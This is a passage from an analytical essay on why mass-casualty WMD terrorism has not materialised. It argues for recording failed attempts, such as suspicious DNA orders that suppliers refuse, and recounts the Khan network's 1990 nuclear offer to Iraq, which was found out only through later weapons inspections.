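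The absence of later disasters is also hard to interpret. After Aum's attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Nothing on the scale they feared has happened. Good defences could explain that, but so could the difficulty of making the weapons or a shortage of people who want to use them. These explanations favour different layers, and three failures are not enough to choose between them.

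Governments and companies could learn more by recording failed attempts. DNA suppliers could report how many suspicious orders they refuse, how many they pass to the police and how long the police take to reply. Hospitals and laboratories could do the same for unusual samples. These figures would include many false alarms, but would show how often a warning reaches someone who acts on it.

Many successes probably go unrecorded, and one from the Khan case came to light only by accident. In late 1990, Khan's network offered to help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials suspected a trap because Pakistan was an American ally, and they appear to have turned the offer down. Outsiders learned of it because Iraq lost a war the following year and had to admit weapons inspectors, who found a memo about the offer in 1995.
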